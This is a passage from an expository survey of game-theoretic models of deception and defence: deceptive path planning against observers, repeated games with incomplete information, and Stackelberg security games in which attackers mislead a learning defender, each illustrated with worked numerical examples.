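The two-target example has only a few strategies, but on a realistic map the number of prefix cuts can grow faster than exponentially, so the defender can't compare them one by one. Bernardini and colleagues show that the defender's best response to a given attacker splits into two easier problems.

The defender must first work out which target to protect if it stops now. It multiplies each target's probability given the prefix by the average chance of protecting that target over the walks that could follow, then chooses the target with the highest product. Bernardini and colleagues call this a maximum a posteriori choice, a term that usually means picking the most probable hypothesis, but here the most probable target may be the wrong one to protect. Suppose the chance of protecting a target at distance x is q(x) = x/4. A target with probability 0.6 at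 distance 1 gives a product of 0.15, while one with probability 0.4 at distance 4 gives 0.4. The defender should protect the second, because it will probably be too late to save the first.

The second problem is whether to stop at all. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches a random process and has to choose when to act. The solution works backwards from the ends of the walks. Write stop(s) for the highest product at prefix s, and value(s) for what the defender can expect at s if it acts optimally from then on. Then

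value(s) = the larger of stop(s) and the average of value(s′) over the possible next prefixes s′

The average is weighted by the attacker's probability of taking each next step. At the end of a walk the attacker has arrived, so value(s) is q(0). The defender calculates the values for the longest prefixes first and the origin last. During the game, it stops at the first prefix where stopping is worth at least as much as continuing.

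In the two-target example with q(x) = x/4, suppose the attacker takes short walks 90% of the time. Stopping at the origin is worth 1/2 × (0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.39. Continuing to watch is worth 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4, or about 0.48, so the defender waits. If the attacker takes short walks only half the time, stopping is worth about 0.44 and continuing about 0.38, so the defender protects a target at once. At the equilibrium frequency of two thirds, both choices are worth 5/12.

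The attacker's best response is simpler to find. For each target separately, the attacker picks the walk on which the defender is least likely to protect that target in time.

### Reaching an equilibrium by repeated play

These best responses assume that each side knows the other's strategy. To find an equilibrium, Bernardini and colleagues use fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s. The computer plays the game against itself over many rounds. In each round, each side chooses a best response to its opponent's average behaviour in all earlier rounds. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' average behaviour always converges to an equilibrium.

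Suppose that in the two-target example the attacker starts with short walks and the defender starts by deciding at the origin. In the second round the defender switches to waiting, because it has seen only short walks. By the third round the defender has waited half the time, so the attacker switches to long walks. From then on, the attacker favours long walks whenever the defender has decided at the origin in less than two thirds of the rounds so far, and the defender favours waiting whenever the attacker has taken short walks in more than two thirds of them. These shares swing less as the rounds add up.

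Each side calculates its strategy before the real encounter and doesn't revise it during play, though the defender's strategy already specifies what to do after every prefix.

Researchers in network security had already combined optimal stopping with fictitious play. In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022), an attacker and a defender each decide when to act in a computer network. The calculated strategies did almost as well in an emulated network as in simulation. The model covers when each side acts but not which action it takes, so the defender has no target to identify. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses the same methods for a defender who can act several times. The attacker chooses when to start and end its intrusion, and the defender acts when its belief about what is happening enters a certain range.

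### Tests on a grid and a city map

Bernardini and colleagues tried their method on two maps, an open grid of 30 × 30 squares and a 256 × 256 map of part of Shanghai with obstacles. They placed the origin and between two and five targets at random, and ran 200 problems for each map and number of targets. The attacker could choose from up to 1,000 walks per target. The chance of protecting the right target was

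q(x) = the smaller of 1 and t · x / M

where M is the length of the longest walk and t is a whole number from 1 to 4. A higher t means more saturation. Fictitious play ran for 10,000 rounds on the grid and 1,000 on the Shanghai map.

They compared the resulting defender with two fixed rules. Under the baseline rule, the defender decides at the origin and always protects the furthest target. Under the perimeter rule, the defender draws a boundary around each target at half the target's distance from the origin, and protects the first target whose boundary the attacker crosses.

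The game-theoretic defender earned clearly more than either rule, and its advantage grew with the number of targets. All defenders did better with a higher t except the baseline, which Bernardini and colleagues treat as independent of t. Rewards usually fell as the number of targets rose, but on the Shanghai map the fifth target slightly raised the rewards of the game-theoretic defender and the perimeter rule. The researchers attribute this to the map's layout. On the grid, the average running time grew roughly linearly with the number of targets, but the growth was less regular on the Shanghai map.

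Both rules are easy to outperform. The baseline ignores what the attacker does, so with five equally likely targets it is wrong four times out of five. The perimeter rule responds to the attacker, but always at the same distance, however clear the route has been. When t is 1 and the attacker takes a shortest path, half the journey is over by the time the rule responds, so it has at most an even chance of protecting the target even if it picks the right one. An attacker who knows the rule can also cross a decoy's boundary first and make the defender commit to the wrong target.

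Moreover, if fictitious play came close to an equilibrium, the two rules could not have beaten it, whether they faced the equilibrium attacker or one that had adapted to them. In a zero-sum game, no strategy earns the defender more against an equilibrium attacker than the defender's equilibrium strategy, and none has a better worst case. The tests therefore show the size of the gap, and that the method runs on maps much larger than the 6 × 6 grids typical of Ang and colleagues' experiments.

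A more demanding baseline would have been an ordinary goal recogniser that protects a target as soon as that target's probability passes a threshold, say 0.75. Bernardini and colleagues say they can't compare their method directly with traditional recognisers because the frameworks differ too much. But adding a threshold would turn a recogniser into a defender, and the comparison would show how much of the gain comes from anticipating a deceptive attacker and how much from reacting to the route.

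The attacker also had fewer options than the theory allows. The researchers generated its walks with Yen's algorithm, which lists routes from shortest to longest. On an open grid, a target 6 squares across and 7 squares up has 1,716 shortest paths, so for many targets all 1,000 walks must have been equally short. The attacker could still choose one that stayed ambiguous for longer, but it could not take a detour. These problems therefore left out the choice between a short, revealing walk and a long, ambiguous one, which is central to the two-target example.

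## How much should a moving agent reveal to an observer who updates correctly?

An agent that acts on private information also gives some of it away. The choice between a short, revealing walk and a long, ambiguous one is one case of this problem. In reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out when using private information is worth revealing some of it. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), these reports from the early 1960s founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information. In the basic model, two players play the same zero-sum game many times. Before the first round, chance picks one of several versions of the game, and only one player learns which. The players see each other's actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs.

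### When to use a secret and when to keep it

Suppose that every night a smuggler lands goods on one of two beaches and a coastguard patrols one of them. Only one beach has a buyer, and it is the same one every night. The smuggler knows which, but the coastguard at first thinks the two are equally likely. The smuggler earns 1 if he lands at the buyer's beach while the coastguard is at the other, and 0 otherwise. Each morning, the coastguard finds out where the smuggler landed but not whether he was paid.

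On a single night, the smuggler should go to the buyer. The coastguard can only guess, so he earns 1/2 on average. If he does this every night, the coastguard knows the right beach after the first landing, and he earns nothing from then on. If he instead chooses a beach by tossing a coin, his landings carry no information. He reaches the buyer on half the nights and avoids the patrol on half of those, so he earns 1/4 per night for as long as he likes. In a long game, he should therefore behave as if he didn't know where the buyer was. (If he knows which night is the last, he can go straight to the buyer then.)

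In other games the informed player should use the secret openly. Suppose there are buyers on both beaches, but the patrol can make arrests on only one, and the smuggler loses 1 if he meets it there. He can land on the safe beach every night. The coastguard soon works out which beach is safe but can't use this to hurt him.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases and everything in between. Let p be the uninformed player's belief that a particular version of the game is the real one. Let u(p) be what the informed player earns per round if it has to act in the same way whichever version is real, so that its actions reveal nothing. Now draw the graph of u and stretch a string tightly over the top of it. The height of the string at p is written Cav u(p), short for concavification. The theorem, as *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) restates it, is that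 the infinitely repeated game is worth exactly

Cav u(p)

to the informed player.

For the smuggler with one buyer, u(p) = p(1 − p). This curve bulges upwards, so the string lies along it and he should reveal nothing. In the game with one safe beach, u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and sags between them. The string runs straight across at 0, above the curve, so he does best by revealing everything.

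Partial revelation is best when the string touches the curve at beliefs between these extremes. Suppose u is 1 when p is 1/4 or 3/4, and 0 when p is 0, 1/2 or 1, with straight lines between these points. At a belief of 1/2, concealment and full disclosure both earn 0. But the informed player can begin by choosing between two actions, taking the first with probability 3/4 in one version of the game and 1/4 in the other. This moves the belief to 3/4 or 1/4. If the player then conceals everything else it knows, it earns 1 per round.

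The theorem is about infinitely repeated games. In a game of N rounds, the informed player can earn more in total than N times Cav u(p), but under some technical conditions the excess is at most a constant times √N. By contrast, the agent makes its journey only once, each detour makes the journey longer, and the agent reveals its goal by arriving. It therefore has to decide how long to hide its goal and how much extra distance to travel to do so.

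### An observer that guards against the worst case

In *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023), a Mover crosses a grid to collect bananas from one of two goals. After each move, an Eater who doesn't know which goal is real eats one banana from either goal, or half a banana from each. The Mover wants the Eater to eat as few bananas as possible at the real goal before the Mover arrives.

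The Eater has no prior probabilities and forms no beliefs. It considers how many bananas it would have eaten at the real goal if the left goal were real and how many if the right goal were real, and tries to make the smaller number as large as possible.

On a grid without diagonal moves or obstacles, every move changes the Mover's distance to each goal by one step. Rostobaya and colleagues call a move ambiguous if it brings the Mover closer to both goals or further from both, and explicit if it brings the Mover closer to one goal and further from the other. They prove that the following strategies form an equilibrium.

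- The Mover takes a shortest path to its real goal and makes all the ambiguous moves first.
- After an explicit move, the Eater eats from the goal that the Mover has approached.
- After an ambiguous move, the Eater adds the number of bananas it has already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance from that goal. It eats from the goal with the lower total, or half from each if the totals are equal.

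In the small grid from the earlier examples, the agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goals are in the top corners, each 7 moves away. Upward moves are ambiguous and sideways moves are explicit. The table shows how three routes to the right-hand goal fare against this Eater.

| Route | Moves | Bananas eaten at the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| Up the middle, then right | 7 | 5 |
| Two squares left, up, then right | 11 | 6 |
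| Right, then up the edge | 7 | 6.5 |

An Eater who knew the goal would eat 7 bananas. If the Mover goes up the middle, it loses half a banana on each of the four upward moves and a whole one on each of the three sideways moves, for a total of 5. The third route has the same moves in a different order, but when the Mover turns upwards, the Eater still has to catch up at the right-hand goal.

Exaggeration doesn't help the Mover. When the Mover steps towards the decoy, the Eater eats there, and the step may also save the Mover up to one banana on later ambiguous moves. But each step towards the decoy requires an extra step back, during which the Eater eats a banana at the real goal. The saving can at best cancel this loss. In an example from Rostobaya and colleagues, the Mover lost four bananas on the equilibrium path, five if it made explicit moves first and six if it exaggerated.

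The Eater's caution can reduce how much it eats. Rostobaya and colleagues compared this Eater with one that takes half from each goal after every ambiguous move. From one starting square, the alternative eats 7 bananas instead of 6 if the second goal is real, but only 1.5 instead of 3 if the first is. The cautious Eater does better in the worst case. But if the second goal is real more than 60% of the time, the alternative eats more on average, and an Eater without beliefs about which goal is real can't take advantage of that.

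### A defender that knows the odds

*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the observer a prior and extends the game to any network of roads. An attacker travels to one of two goals. The observer is a defender who knows the probability of each goal being real, but only the attacker knows which one is. After each move, the defender receives resources in proportion to the length of the move and puts them on one goal, where they have to stay. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal when it arrives. If the defender knew the real goal, it would put everything there, and the attacker would take the shortest path. The resources at the goal would then equal the length of that path.

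The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the defender at each stage. The defender's choices must be optimal given its beliefs, the attacker must have nothing to gain by changing its strategy, and the beliefs must follow from the attacker's strategy by Bayes' rule. The paper uses a weak version, which leaves beliefs unspecified after moves the attacker would never make in equilibrium.

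Searching all possible histories for an equilibrium is hopeless, since the attacker can wander for as long as it likes. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues instead start from a simple rule for the defender. It keeps a record of the closest the attacker has so far come to the likelier goal. After each move, it puts that move's resources on the likelier goal with probability

(old record − new record) / length of the move

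and otherwise on the less likely goal. Only new progress counts. If the attacker backs away and returns, the return trip doesn't count until it beats the record. This is hardly more memory than the stationary defenders in Ang and colleagues' game had, but it lets the defender take some account of the route.

Under this rule, an attacker bound for the likelier goal has the same expected cost on every route that avoids the decoy. Suppose the goal is 10 away and the attacker takes a road of length 4 that brings it to within 7. The defender puts 4 units of resources on the likelier goal with probability 3/4, so the attacker's expected cost is 3, which is exactly the distance gained. A road that leads away from the goal adds no expected cost. By the time the attacker arrives, its record distance to the goal has gone from 10 to 0, so the expected costs add up to 10. A route through the decoy can't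 bring the total below 10 either.

Deception therefore gains this attacker nothing, but an attacker heading for the less likely goal can reduce its loss. That loss is the length of its route minus its progress towards the likelier goal, so its best route makes a lot of progress towards both goals.

On the small grid, suppose the left goal is real with probability 0.6. A right-bound attacker who goes up the middle gets 4 steps closer to the left goal, and the defender puts the resources there. The attacker's cost is 3, because only the last 3 moves count. Going two squares left first would raise the cost to 5, because the return trip is longer, and going right first would raise it to 6. A left-bound attacker also goes up the middle, at the full cost of 7. The average cost is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4.

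Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues measure the effect of deception by the value of information, the share of the full-information payoff that the defender loses because it doesn't know the goal:

value of information = (full-information payoff − actual payoff) / full-information payoff

Here it is (7 − 5.4) / 7, or 23%. It would be 29% with even odds, but only 6% with odds of 0.9 to 0.1, because few attackers would be heading for the goal where deception helps. With even odds the average cost would be 5, the same as against the Eater, but the Eater imposes equal costs on both types of attacker, while this defender imposes a cost of 7 on one type and 3 on the other.

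### Why some attackers give themselves away

On the grid, both types of attacker can share a route until they have to part, and the likelier type loses nothing by joining in. Other maps require the likelier type to randomise. Consider a road map with two ways out of the start:

- A direct road of length 4 leads to the left goal.
- A second road reaches a bridge after 1 unit and a fork after 2 more. Each goal is 2 beyond the fork.

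The left goal is real with probability 0.6. Right-bound attackers have to take the bridge road unless they go through the left goal. Left-bound attackers can take either road, but the bridge road is 1 unit longer for them.

If left-bound attackers all take the direct road, the defender can identify anyone on the bridge road as right-bound, and puts all its resources on the right goal. If they all take the bridge road, the defender's belief in the left goal stays at 0.6 until the fork, so it puts the resources from the first 3 units of road on the left goal. This helps right-bound attackers, but left-bound attackers have a cost of 5, compared with 4 on the direct road. The table shows the attackers' average cost when the defender makes the best use of what it can infer.

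| Left-bound attackers who take the bridge road | Belief in the left goal on that road | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4 |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| All | 0.6 | 3.8 |

The best proportion is two thirds. By Bayes' rule, the belief in the left goal on the bridge road is then

(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

The remaining third of left-bound attackers, who make up 20% of all attackers, take the direct road, which reveals their goal at once. The defender's belief that the attacker is left-bound therefore rises to 1 with probability 0.2 and falls to 0.5 with probability 0.8, so it still averages 0.6. This is the same kind of split as in Aumann and Maschler's theorem, with some attackers revealing their goal so that the others can hide theirs more effectively.

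At a belief of exactly 0.5, the defender does equally well by protecting either goal, so it is willing to follow the progress rule. The first unit of the bridge road brings the attacker no closer to the left goal, so the defender puts that unit's resources on the right goal. The next 2 units do bring the attacker closer to the left goal, so the defender puts their resources there. A left-bound attacker loses 4 on either road, so it has no reason to prefer one. A right-bound attacker loses 3 instead of 5.

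The general construction divides the best route for an attacker heading to the less likely goal into three phases. The phases for priors of 0.6 and 0.4 are as follows.

| Phase | Where the rule puts resources | Belief in the likelier goal | Attackers still on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Always on the likelier goal | 0.6 | All |
| II | Sometimes on each | 0.5 | All those bound for the less likely goal, and two thirds of the others |
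| III | Always on the less likely goal | 0 | Only those bound for the less likely goal |

At the end of Phase I, a third of the attackers bound for the likelier goal leave the shared route and take a shortest path to it. The rest leave at the end of Phase II. For priors b₁ and b₂, with b₁ the larger, the proportion of these attackers that stays on the shared route through Phase II is b₂/b₁. (The paper's sentence introducing this formula swaps the two proportions, but the formula agrees with the later test.) The routes don't depend on the priors.

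Any of the phases can be missing. The bridge road has no Phase I, and the grid has no Phase II, which means nobody has to randomise on the grid. One of the paper's example maps has only Phase III, and the attacker's best plan there is to go straight to its goal.

The argument that these strategies form an equilibrium depends on the defender not needing to plan ahead. The attacker's route doesn't depend on where the resources go, and each allocation affects only the resources from that move, so the defender's best choice is to assign them all to the goal it currently considers more probable. It will divide its resources between the goals only if its belief is exactly 0.5, so the attackers' mixing has to produce that belief in Phase II.

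This construction specifies what to do at every junction, whereas each side chose once in the feint example. It also works from any starting point in any network where the attacker can reach both goals from everywhere.

### How equilibrium play compares with simpler strategies

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues first tested the strategies on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles and priors of 0.6 and 0.4. The likelier goal was 15 moves away, so attackers bound for it had an average loss of 15. The overall equilibrium value was 11.4, so attackers bound for the less likely goal had a loss of 6.

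The next test used a naive defender, which calculated its belief from Dragan and colleagues' cost-based model of an observer and put all its resources on whichever goal seemed more probable. Against the equilibrium attacker, it achieved 11.0, only 3.5% less than the equilibrium defender.

However, its results for the two types were very different. When the less likely goal was real, it put 15 units there instead of 6. When the more likely goal was real, it averaged 8.3 instead of 15, because it put only 5 there if the attacker stayed on the shared route through Phase II. These differences almost cancel out because the attacker's mixing keeps the correct belief at 0.5 in Phase II, so a defender loses no more on average by backing the wrong goal there than it gains by backing the right one. The loss of 0.4 must have come from other parts of the journey.

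The experiments also used randomly generated 20 × 20 grids with obstacles on 0% to 40% of the squares, with 200 grids for each density. The start, goals and priors were the same in every grid. On the empty grid, the naive defender made the same choices as the equilibrium defender and lost nothing.

This doesn't make the naive defender safe. The equilibrium attacker isn't trying to exploit it, and Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues report no test against an attacker who is. On the small grid, with a 0.6 prior on the left goal, the naive defender protects the left goal whenever the attacker is in the middle column or further left, and the right goal otherwise. A left-bound attacker who knows this can move one square right, go up to the top row and then turn left. Only its last 4 moves then count against it, instead of 7. A right-bound attacker can't get its count below 3.

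| | Equilibrium attacker | Attacker who exploits the naive defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium defender** | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Naive defender** | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The naive defender loses a third of its payoff once the attacker adapts to it, even though the grid has no obstacles.

The experiments also tested the equilibrium defender against simpler attackers, which followed the exaggerated and ambiguous paths that Dragan and colleagues' method generates. Both kinds did worse than the equilibrium attacker on the 20 × 20 grids. They couldn't have beaten it, for the same reason that the two fixed rules in Bernardini and colleagues' tests couldn't beat equilibrium play. Ambiguity did better than exaggeration, the reverse of their order against a naive observer. A detour towards the decoy lengthens the journey, and an attacker bound for the likelier goal gains nothing from it.

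On average, deception became less effective as the researchers added obstacles, but its effectiveness varied more from map to map. Obstacles help the attacker if they lengthen the part of the journey that is consistent with both goals, and hurt the attacker if they make the routes to the two goals separate early.

### More goals, random movement and continuous motion

The construction's main limits are that there can be only two candidate goals, the attacker always ends up where it meant to go, and only the attacker has private information. The last limit keeps the mathematics manageable, because both players can work out what the defender believes. When both sides have private information, even Aumann and Maschler's infinitely repeated games can lack a value, according to *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012).

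Pan and colleagues removed the first two limits in a game with the roles reversed, where the attacker has to infer the real asset from where the defender sends resources. The same mixture of signalling and concealment appears. In their example on a 4 × 4 grid, the attacker initially gives one of two assets a 0.2 probability of being real. On its first move, the defender sends resources to that asset with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it isn't. If the attacker sees resources go there, it raises its probability that the asset is real to 0.53.

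On the path that Pan and colleagues analyse, both types of defender then behave identically until the attacker reaches a square where it has to choose between the assets. At a belief of 0.53, the two choices have the same expected payoff for the attacker, so the defender has revealed just enough to leave it indifferent between them.

The defender's expected payoff is −16.68, which is 19% better than the −20.6 it would get if the attacker knew the real asset. Pan and colleagues also tried a defender that always sends resources to the real asset. Against the equilibrium attacker, it did exactly as well as the equilibrium defender. But an attacker who knew this defender's strategy could identify the asset from the first allocation and bring the payoff back down to −20.6.

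*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies vehicles that move continuously and are penalised for accelerating. One of its test cases is a game that G. Hexner solved in 1979. Two players each want to finish close to a target, but only one of them knows which of two possible locations is the real one. In equilibrium, the informed player moves the same way for either target until a critical time, then heads openly for the real one. In the paper's version, the critical time is about halfway through the game.

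The method relies on an earlier result that, at any point in such a game, the informed player never needs to randomise over more actions than there are possible targets. This reduces an infinite choice of movements to a tree with a few branches at each step. An outer calculation sets how likely the informed player is to take each branch, given its target, and therefore how the observer's belief changes. An inner calculation finds the best movements for both players given those beliefs. The program then adjusts the branch probabilities to improve the informed player's outcome and repeats both calculations.

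In the second test, a drone heads for one of two landing zones while an adversary tries to work out which. The program recalculated the drone's strategy in about 0.07 seconds on average, fast enough to do so at every step. When random disturbances affected the adversary's speed, recalculating lowered the drone's cost by about 0.1 on average over 1,600 runs, though the results varied widely. The method is fast only for the informed player. The observer has to solve a different problem, to which the shortcuts apply less fully, and Ghimire and colleagues leave it for later work.

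## What does an observer gain by committing to a response in advance?

The defenders in the last two sections respond while the attacker is on its way. In practice, a defender often has to choose its routine first, and an attacker can study that routine before acting. In a Stackelberg game, which models this order of play, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and responds.

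In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with fewer guards than targets, and the follower is an attacker who chooses one target. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, which can be summarised as a probability of covering each target. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where the guards will be on the day of the attack.

Several security agencies have used schedules based on such games. *Game Theory for Security* (An and Tambe, 2012) describes programs that randomised checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport from 2007, assigned US air marshals to international flights from 2009, and planned Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston from 2011. The agencies used these programs partly because human schedulers are bad at being unpredictable.

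The usual solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender chooses the coverage that is best for itself, knowing that the attacker will pick the target with the highest expected payoff given that coverage. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, it is assumed to pick the one the defender prefers. The defender can usually bring this about by covering that target very slightly less.

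### When commitment helps

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets. If the attacker strikes the guarded target, both sides get 0. If the attacker strikes target 1 while it is unguarded, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 1. If the unguarded target is target 2, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3.

If the defender covers target 1 with probability c and target 2 with probability 1 − c, the attacker expects 1 − c from target 1 and 3c from target 2. These are equal when c is 1/4, and the attacker then expects 3/4 from either target. The defender would much prefer an attack on target 2, because it loses only 1/4 on average there, compared with 9/4 on target 1. By covering target 2 slightly less than 3/4 of the time, the defender makes the attacker prefer target 2 and loses about 1/4.

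Without commitment, the guard would cover target 1 just as often, but the defender would lose 3/4. If the attacker always chose target 2, the defender would want to always guard it, and an attacker who foresaw this would switch to target 1. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore chooses target 1 a quarter of the time. Commitment helps because the attacker can rely on the defender not to move the guard.

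This advantage disappears in a zero-sum game. Suppose the attacker's gains are 3 and 1, the same as the defender's losses. The defender should now cover target 1 with probability 3/4. Its expected loss is then 3/4 whichever target the attacker chooses, whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities. This is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. In any zero-sum game, an attacker who sees the commitment chooses whatever is worst for the defender. The equilibrium strategy already maximises the defender's payoff against such an attacker, so announcing it does not change the defender's expected payoff.

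### Misleading a defender who learns

To choose which strategy to commit to, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. Some algorithms learn this by committing to a series of strategies and observing which target the attacker chooses each time. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, showed that an attacker can exploit these algorithms by imitating an attacker with different payoffs.

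In the two-target example, the real attacker values the targets at 1 and 3 but can behave as if it valued them at 3 and 1. When the defender tries covering each target half the time, the attacker chooses target 1, although it would gain more at target 2. The defender concludes that the game is zero-sum and covers target 1 with probability 3/4. An attacker of the imitated type would then find both targets equally good, so the real attacker can choose target 2 without revealing its true values.

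| | Coverage of target 1 | Defender's loss | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Commitment, attacker honest | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Commitment, attacker imitates values 3 and 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/4 |

The manipulation triples the attacker's gain and cancels everything the defender had gained by committing.

Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker who can imitate any type always has a best imitation that makes the defender play its maximin strategy. If that strategy covers every target some of the time but none all of the time, every best imitation has this effect, and one of them is to imitate the zero-sum type. The defender gains nothing from learning about the attacker in this case, because it could have calculated its maximin strategy without that information.

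This is because the defender can always guarantee its maximin payoff, so it never accepts less from the attack it expects. In the example, it can limit its loss to 3/4, so if it expects an attack on target 2, it won't leave that target open more than 3/4 of the time. The attacker can therefore gain at most 3 × 3/4 = 9/4 from target 2, and it gains exactly that by imitating the zero-sum type.

### Committing to a policy

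The defender can respond by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. In Gan and colleagues' scheme, it announces a policy that specifies its coverage for each type the attacker might appear to be. If that type would find several targets equally good, the policy also specifies which one to steer the attacker towards.

In the example, the defender could cover target 1 with probability 0.74 instead of 0.75 whenever the attacker appears to value the targets at 3 and 1. An attacker with those values would then strictly prefer target 1. An impostor must also attack target 1 to keep up the pretence, and gains 0.26, compared with 0.75 from being honest. Against a real attacker of that type, the defender's loss rises only from 0.75 to 0.78.

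The defender's adjustment has to depend on the attacker's apparent type. If the defender also reduced the coverage of target 1 when the attacker honestly showed values of 1 and 3, that attacker would switch to target 1, and the defender's loss would rise from 0.25 to 2.28.

Some impostors are harder to deter without increasing the defender's loss to the real attackers they imitate. An attacker who imitates values of 2 and 1 gets the defender to cover target 1 with probability 2/3, and gains 2 by attacking target 2. The defender could steer this type towards target 1 instead, but its loss to a real attacker with those values would rise from 2/3 to 1.

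To compare policies, the researchers first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. For each attacker type, they divide the defender's payoff under the policy by its payoff against an honest attacker. The policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. They don't judge policies by the defender's worst payoff, because no policy can beat the maximin value against an attacker whose real interests are zero-sum, so ignoring the manipulation would count as optimal.

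Their algorithm finds the best policy for any finite list of types. To test whether an efficiency of, say, 0.9 is possible, it takes the types in order, starting with the one against which the defender would do best if the attacker were honest. For each type, it works out the least coverage of each target that meets two conditions:

- An attack on that target leaves the defender with at least 90% of what it would get from an honest attacker of this type.
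- No type earlier in the order would gain by imitating this one.

The algorithm builds a policy from these minimum levels and checks whether its efficiency reaches 0.9. If it doesn't, no policy can reach 0.9, so the algorithm tries a lower value. Under the resulting policy, every type does best by being honest.

In tests on randomly generated games, the defender's loss from ignoring manipulation depended on which types the attacker could imitate. The loss was small when the types were purely random, but large when they always included the zero-sum type. In the latter case, the best policy often brought the defender close to its payoff against an honest attacker. A defender could rarely rule out the zero-sum type, since attackers often do want whatever hurts the defender most.

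For cases where the defender can't list the types, Gan and colleagues suggest a simpler policy. The defender plays its usual commitment but chooses at random which of the equally good targets to steer the attacker towards, favouring those where it loses less. Honest attackers lose nothing, since they value these targets equally. In their tests, this policy usually did better than no countermeasure but worse than the best policy. It doesn't always deter imitation. In the two-target example, an attacker who imitates values of 3 and 1 would gain 9/4 half the time and 1/4 the other half, an average of 5/4, which is still more than it gains by being honest.

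### When lying has a price

Gan and colleagues ignore what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning, arguing that the learning is short and the final strategies last a long time. In the example, the attacker gives up 1 by choosing target 1 when the defender covers both targets equally, then gains an extra 3/2 in each later round. The initial loss can matter more when there are only a few rounds.

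In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied games of two or three rounds, mainly ones in which both sides move at the same time. The defender knows the probability of each attacker type and updates it by Bayes' rule after every attack. An attacker lies if it chooses a target that isn't the best for it in the current round.

The defender can counter this by playing an equilibrium in which its beliefs already allow for lying. The researchers proved that an equilibrium always exists in which both sides' choices depend only on the attacker's past targets, not on where the guards were. This shrinks the problem enough for a program to solve small games. The program measures how far a pair of strategies is from meeting the best-response conditions for both sides, and searches for a pair where that gap is zero.

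In randomly generated games with two types, attackers lied most when the defender was unsure of their type. A lie barely changes the beliefs of a defender who is already almost certain. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough guards for all of them. In three-round games, an attacker who had lied in the first round often lied again in the second. An attacker who had been honest in the first round rarely lied in the second if the defender already thought its real type likely.

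A defender who updated its beliefs assuming that attackers never lie lost significantly, and the attacker gained significantly. Equilibrium play greatly reduced both the loss and the gain, although Nguyen and colleagues show this only in graphs and do not state the size of the effect. The computation also grows quickly, taking more than 24 minutes with three rounds and five targets.

One proven result covers repeated Stackelberg games with two targets, two attacker types and one guard. If the defender doesn't randomise over which mixed strategy to announce, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. This is consistent with the earlier two-target example, because the defender there took every attack at face value. In an equilibrium, the defender allows for lying, which can remove the attacker's reason to lie.

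### Pretending to be careless

An attacker can also lie about how carefully it chooses. Many security models assume quantal response, in which people usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an attack on target i is proportional to

e^(λ · Uᵢ)

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff there. This is the same exponential rule as in the cost-based recognition formula, with λ in place of β. When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, it becomes fully rational. The defender knows the payoffs and estimates λ from past attacks.

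*Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one guard and two targets. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard target 1** | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| **Guard target 2** | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against a rational attacker, the defender always guards target 1. The attacker still prefers target 1, where it gets 1 rather than 0, and the defender gets 10. But if the attacker has been choosing at random, a defender who guards target 1 risks losing 100 at target 2 half the time, so it guards target 2 instead. This leaves target 1 open, raising the attacker's average payoff from 1 to 4.5 and lowering the defender's from 10 to −9.5.

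In a zero-sum game, this kind of deception never benefits the attacker. The defender responds to any imitated λ with the coverage that most hurts an attacker who really has that λ, and the attacker does best by being fully rational.

To counter this, the defender commits to a rule that assigns a strategy to each estimate of λ. Nguyen and colleagues divide the possible values of λ into intervals and assign one strategy to each interval. Against a fixed strategy, an attacker with a higher λ never does worse, so the attacker will imitate the highest λ in some interval. For each interval, the algorithm finds the defender's best strategy that still makes the attacker prefer that interval, and it assigns the other intervals the strategy that gives the attacker the lowest payoff. It then picks the interval with the highest payoff for the defender.

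In simulated games with up to 100 targets, attackers facing an unsuspecting defender tended to imitate low values of λ. Against the new rule they imitated values close to 10, the highest the test allowed, so their behaviour was almost honest. The defender recovered much of what it had lost to deception.

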